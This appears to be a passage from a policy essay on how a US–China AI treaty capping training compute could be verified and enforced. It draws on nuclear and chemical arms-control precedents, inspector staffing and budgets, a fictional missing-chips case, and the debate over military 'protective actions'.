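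The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. No monitoring result could reassure someone certain of that. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns American officials against binding commitments and even "verifiable metrics". A standard strict enough to satisfy these treaty opponents would require more intrusive monitoring, which would revive the fear of spying.

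The 1987 negotiations suggest that states can escape this cycle. The two sides dropped proposals to inspect anywhere they chose and accepted visits to listed sites, with permanent monitors outside one factory in each country. They could accept this partly because the treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, so finding even one after the deadline would prove a violation. A complete ban on large training runs would have a similar advantage.

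### Ways to reveal less

Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that each system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that it is conjecture whether any system could do this against a determined government. Arms control offers three partial solutions.

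Managed access lets inspectors see enough of a site to answer a specific question, while the host hides the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, log off computers or have inspectors choose a few rooms at random, but it must then try to answer their question another way. Brazil used a similar arrangement in 2004 at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. It put panels around the centrifuges to hide their design, and after months of dispute the IAEA agreed to check the surrounding pipes and the uranium going in and out. In a data centre, inspectors could likewise trace every cable without seeing the AI model.

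An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only whether it meets an agreed test. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check weapons plutonium inside a closed container. It compared the amount and type of plutonium with agreed values, then showed a green or red light. Prototypes worked, but the governments never put the system into use. The sealed computers proposed for recomputation would work on the same principle.

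Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if inspectors may ask repeatedly. If they could ask whether a training run was larger than any number they chose, ten questions would narrow the range of possible sizes to about a thousandth of the original. Parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

The third solution is to apply different rules to military sites. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that is not banned, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency and promise not to put the material into weapons, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil and Australia have been negotiating the first arrangements of this kind. A narrower exception applied at Iran's Parchin military site in 2015, where Iranian technicians took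 samples themselves while the IAEA watched on camera.

Exempting all military work could leave the most dangerous projects unmonitored, so the Parchin method is a better model for AI. Cleared local staff could open servers and connect instruments while inspectors watched on video and gave instructions, although the staff could still deceive the inspectors about anything off camera.

Inspectors from a country with its own frontier laboratories could go easy on those laboratories or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. The Lowy Institute therefore recommends Australia, which has no frontier laboratories, but admits that Australia's alliance with the United States makes it less than neutral. Choosing Australia would reduce the risk of commercial spying, but China would still worry about what Australian inspectors told Washington.

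AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could accept much more disclosure by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology. This could start soon because it relies on people and records. But auditors would learn methods that could shorten their own country's breakout time if the treaty collapsed, and access to companies would not cover secret government projects.

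### A data centre shared with an intelligence agency

A data centre might hold 20,000 H100s, with a commercial laboratory using 15,000 and an intelligence agency renting the other 5,000. If inspectors meter the whole building's power and review the laboratory's records in detail, they could subtract the laboratory's power use from the total to estimate how hard the agency's chips are working. A rival could learn something valuable from a sudden rise on the night of a military crisis, even though no inspector had entered the agency's rooms.

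The agency would presumably refuse to let foreigners examine its work. But if inspectors ignored its chips, the laboratory could move a forbidden training run onto them. The practical answer is to put the agency's chips in a closed hall with its own power supply and no fast connection to the laboratory. Inspectors would check the walls and cables and count the covered servers, as American and Russian inspectors counted covered warheads under New START. Harack recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be simpler still for new data centres.

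Inspectors would still not know what the agency was computing, so they would have to assume the worst and limit the number of its chips. If the other parties need 180 days to detect, confirm and respond, and the dangerous level is 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest safe number is:

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second × 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 64,000 chips

The agency's 5,000 chips are well below this, provided it has few others elsewhere. If the dangerous level were the MIRI draft's ban threshold, the limit would be 64 chips. Better algorithms would shrink the margin. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, 5,000 chips would become too many after about two years and four months. If it fell by a factor of 60, the highest estimate, this would happen in less than eight months. The parties would then have to reduce the agency's allowance or persuade it to accept checks on its work.

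### What could be verified, and by when

The most thorough study of which AI agreements states could verify comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack and 26 co-authors pessimistically assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work in detail.

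They find that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. Other kinds, above all detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, face both technical and political obstacles in their view. They also find that research and policy measures taken now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. The table gives their assessment of six examples.

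| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
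| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training falls in the fifth row. One scheme would put purpose-built monitoring hardware into data centres and add a jointly checked data centre that could test results without exposing secrets. The "yes" is encouraging because it already takes secret government users into account. But it depends on five years of serious effort, which no government has begun. Inspectors would also still have to find the small data centres that are dangerous under the first assumption.

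### Why arms-control negotiators are doubtful

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, recently interviewed leading arms-control negotiators. It published the results under a title stating that they think there won't be an AI treaty between the United States and China. Gladstone's co-founder Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence does not exist today.

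The Senate is a serious obstacle because ratification takes a two-thirds majority there, but some binding agreements do not need that vote. The first American-Soviet limits on missile launchers were set in 1972 by an interim agreement, which both houses of Congress approved by ordinary majorities. That route is easier, though still difficult in a divided Congress.

Recent experience also supports the negotiators. Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", but there is more room for cooperation on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons.

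When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe arms control helps great powers protect their advantages and that concessions weakened the Soviet Union.

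Seth Center led the U.S. State Department's delegation in Geneva. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that the country's leaders discuss them more openly, and that having several capable models of its own has made China more confident. But he thinks Beijing may prefer to let American companies worry about safety while it sells its models around the world.

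Harack and the negotiators both think a limit on data-centre computation can't be verified today. They seem to disagree more than they do because Harack asks what states could verify if they tried, while the negotiators predict whether states will agree to anything. Better verification tools might make agreement more likely, as new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty possible. Daley replies that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

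Harris expects an AI accident that kills many people to push Trump and Xi into a deal. Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese AI expert, told The Economist in an article carried by Hindustan Times that progress might need "some accident or crisis". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American-Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

After such an accident, however, governments would want an agreement within weeks, and monitoring equipment that takes five years to build would not be ready. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later wrote into the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI needs a similar effort in much shorter cycles, and suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

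## The international body and its handling of suspected breaches

When two governments draw opposite conclusions from the same monitoring data, someone has to decide what to do. The United States and Russia handled such disputes for decades without an international agency. But an AI treaty would also have to cover chip factories and data centres in many other countries, few of which could afford to inspect all the others.

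### Tasks for an international body

If 20 states had covered clusters and each inspected the other 19, they would need 380 inspection programmes. A single international inspectorate would need 20. It could also keep one chip register for all 20 states, which would make it easier to notice that a chip had left one country and never arrived in another. A country that trusts neither the United States nor China might still admit inspectors who work for neither government.

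Past treaties support this argument, though not overwhelmingly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that bilateral treaties in their database let the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors in 47.4%. They see this as strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate, but more than half of the multilateral cases did not use institutional inspectors. They also found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This matters because an AI treaty would rely on meters and cameras that run all year, and somebody has to maintain them.

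Governments would presumably keep intelligence gathering, and the decision on how to respond to a breach, for themselves.

### Three ways to divide the work

Verification needs the fewest institutions when two powers inspect each other directly. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years to watch every truck that left. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A joint commission discussed complaints, and no outside body ruled on them.

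The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each have a permanent secretariat with its own inspectors, and a council of member states that judges the results. The MIRI draft combines a similar structure with separate checks by the United States and China. Its technical body works under a council that initially consists of those two countries.

| | New START | IAEA | MIRI draft |
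|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints staff | Each government appoints its own inspectors | A director general, whom the 35-member board appoints with the approval of the full membership | A director-general, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall; the United States and China also use their own inspectors |
| Who can veto | Either party, because the commission worked by agreement | No single state, because the board can vote | Each council member |
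| Who sees the data | The two parties | The secretariat, which reports its conclusions to the board | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who pays | Each government, for its own inspectors | All member states | Council members |

The chemical weapons organisation resembles the IAEA, but its 41-member council normally needs a two-thirds majority for important decisions.

A small council can act quickly, and it reflects who has the most chips. But the draft gives other countries little say. They may recommend amendments, which take effect once the council agrees, and join its discussions if invited. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make equipment that chip factories depend on, would accept rules that two other governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members and expect states to bargain over the seats.

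A more serious problem is that the council also decides whether a party has broken the treaty, apparently by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that each country will judge the other from its own evidence anyway. That is realistic, but the other parties would still have no official finding in the cases that matter most. Drafters could reduce the problem by letting the technical body publish facts, such as the number of missing chips, without the council's permission, while the council would still decide what those facts meant in law.

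### Staff and money

Existing agencies give some idea of the size of the task. The IAEA has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and many work on subjects such as cancer treatment and reactor safety. Its budget figures below come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and its verification count comes from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The staff and budget figures for the other two organisations are rounded.

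| | IAEA | Chemical weapons organisation | Test-ban organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 | Under 300 |
| Yearly budget | €442 million, including €171 million for nuclear verification | Roughly €80 million | Roughly $130 million |
| Main checks | Nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 | About 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic | A planned network of 337 stations and laboratories; no inspections until its treaty enters into force |

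The IAEA also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at more than 1,300 sites in 2023. That averages about 11 days per site, although a large fuel plant gets far more than a university laboratory.

Suppose an AI treaty covered 1,000 declared data centres, and each travelling inspector spent 100 days a year on site and the rest on travel and reports. Visits at the IAEA's average rate would need only about 110 inspectors. But the MIRI draft calls for continuous on-site verification, and it requires an American and a Chinese inspector to be present to approve each monitored training run. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 5.5 people, if each works 200 eight-hour days a year.

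| Coverage of 1,000 data centres | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| 11 days a year at each | 110 |
| Two resident inspectors at each, as at American nuclear plants | 2,000 |
| Two inspectors on duty at all hours at each | 11,000 |
| Two on duty at all hours at the 100 largest, 11 days a year at the rest | 1,200 |

The last option seems the most sensible, since the largest sites could break the limits fastest. With one support worker for each inspector, the staff would number about 2,400, nearly as many as the whole IAEA employs. This estimate is very rough. Reliable cameras and network taps could replace most night shifts, while searching for hidden sites would require more people.

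Pay may be a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors needed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and those of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the chemical weapons organisation limits most staff to seven years, so it regularly loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate should avoid that rule. At $500,000 each, 1,200 inspectors would cost $600 million a year, more than the IAEA's entire regular budget. But not every inspector has to be a top AI engineer, because counting chips and checking seals require other skills.

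Member states don't readily pay for growing workloads. They kept the IAEA's nominal budget for 2026 and 2027 at its 2025 level, €51 million less over the two years than the agency had proposed. Another €159 million of work planned for 2026 has no regular funding. Meanwhile, the number of sites under safeguards has risen above 1,400.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would pay for everything at first, so either could weaken inspections by paying late. A fee on chips would reduce this risk. An H100 costs roughly $30,000, so a yearly fee of $30 per H100-equivalent, about 0.1% of the purchase price, would raise $600 million from a stock of 20 million. Governments would still have to pass the money on, but a missing payment would be easy to trace.

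### One suspected breach from start to finish

Suppose an exporting country reports that it has shipped 2,000 H100s to Corvane Compute, the fictional operator of Harrow Point. The technical body approved the transfer, but the chips do not appear in the importing country's next register.

The most likely explanation for the missing chips is a mistake, so the technical body would first ask the national authority about them. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for such informal questions. Any party may raise a formal concern, but only the United States and China receive all the technical body's data. Other countries might never learn that the chips were missing, so the body should have to tell at least the exporting country.

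If the authority gives no good answer, a party can send its concern to the importing government, the Director-General and the council. The importing government has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days for an answer.

| Stage | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
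| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | No separate deadline |
| Explanation | 5 days | 10 days |
| Second request, through the council | No deadline | 1 day to pass it on, 10 days to answer |
| Inspectors' final report | No deadline | 30 days after a challenge inspection |
| Finding | Council consensus, no deadline | Council majority, no deadline |

At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 2,000 chips would take 5.8 days to reach the draft's ban threshold. A forbidden run that began on the day of the complaint would be almost over when the explanation arrived. Under the chemical convention's longer deadline, the run would end four days before the explanation arrived. Scher and colleagues concede that even five days may be too long.

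Shorter deadlines would give an honest government less time to search a warehouse or question a shipping company, so it would be better to limit the damage during the wait. The technical body could refuse to approve further deliveries to Corvane until somebody found the missing chips. The draft also requires owners to switch off hardware whose use the technical body cannot verify. That rule could apply to Corvane's other clusters if inspectors came to doubt its records there. Both measures are easy to reverse if the chips are found.

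If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can ask the technical body to gather documents and hold closed expert meetings, or it can approve a challenge inspection. If inspectors found the 2,000 chips still boxed in Corvane's warehouse, the government would have filed an incorrect register, but nobody would have broken the training limit. If they found the chips connected and running at an undeclared site, the government would have to explain what the chips had computed and whether it had known.

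An international body can reach different levels of conclusion for different states. The IAEA does this, according to a summary of its 2025 safeguards statement by El Balad, an Egyptian news site. For 75 states with an Additional Protocol, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 63, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether the states had anything undeclared. An AI body could likewise confirm that a state's declared chips were where they should be without concluding that it had no undeclared chips.

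However, the IAEA's procedure is too slow for AI. In June 2025 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board complained that Iran had failed for more than five years before that to give credible explanations. The agency was asking about old traces of uranium, which are less urgent than a running data centre. An AI treaty could require the council to vote within a fixed time after the inspectors report, and treat a continued refusal to explain as a breach in itself.

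Once a breach is found, the MIRI draft's council could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues think that stating this openly would deter violations, and their draft requires the attacker to explain its aims and stop once the threat has gone. The main objection is that one government could judge the evidence and attack before the council had reviewed it. If that government sat on the council, it could later block criticism of the attack. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to describe a training run as one. Force can also destroy the monitoring it is meant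 to support. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but inspectors lost access to the bombed sites afterwards.

### When a party stops cooperating

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In November it called off a meeting of the joint commission that was supposed to discuss the problem. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation the next month, although the treaty had no procedure for suspension, only for withdrawal with three months' notice.

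Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles. But the United States responded by withholding its own data, and in June 2023 stopped sending notifications and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. American satellites could still see Russian silos and submarines, but only inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. In its report for 2023, the State Department said it could no longer determine whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Observers of an uncooperative state's data centres would have a similar problem, because they could see that a site was running but not what it was computing.

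An international secretariat would be somewhat more robust, since a dispute between two members would not stop it from inspecting the others. The MIRI draft's technical body would have less protection, because it would lose half its founding council and probably much of its income if either the United States or China stopped cooperating.

If a state refused inspectors, suppliers could withhold chips from it, a means of pressure that New START lacked. This would work well against most states but poorly against one with its own chip industry or a large stock of chips.

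A state that cooperates only in part can leave inspectors unable to verify its compliance. In early 2026, for example, the IAEA could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to JNS's *IAEA: Unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after June war*. Inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged sites at least once since the strikes, but Iran kept them out of the sites that had been hit. The agency called this a "loss of continuity of knowledge" because it could no longer match its old records of the material to anything it could see.

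Iran and the IAEA also disagree about the law. In comments published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and it rejects the IAEA chief's view that a state can never suspend the agreement. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that they also disagreed about a June 2026 interim accord between the United States and Iran that had seemed to offer a way to resolve the dispute. An Iranian deputy minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors, while the agency's head insisted that the accord required it. He wanted to start by checking whether the agency's seals were still intact.

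An AI treaty should specify which duties continue during a war or a dispute. It could at least require a state that sends inspectors home to leave seals unbroken and cameras running, and to store the recordings until inspectors return. Such a rule would matter more for AI than for uranium. Inspectors who return after a year and find the same uranium under the same seals have learned most of what they need, but if they find the same chips in the same racks, they still don't know whether the owner has trained a forbidden model in the meantime and copied it elsewhere.

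### Plans for new institutions

Governments have proposed several international bodies for AI, but none of the main plans includes inspectors who could enter a data centre. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate AI development and rules, and to help poorer countries benefit from the technology. The organization might one day host a chip register, but the United States would be unlikely to accept one that its main rival had set up and hosted.

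The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could still help a treaty body, for instance by publishing estimates of how fast training methods improve, which the parties would need when reviewing a cap on computation.

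Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how developers build and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Britain hopes the G20 will accept a similar idea. According to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying Politico, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "compact" based on four principles: human control of AI, openness about what laboratories discover, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and wide benefits from the technology.

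British officials see this as a first stage, with standards that companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal global agreement would come later, and they expect resistance from the United States, China or both. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, although he has told members of parliament that this would be too late to agree on safeguards.
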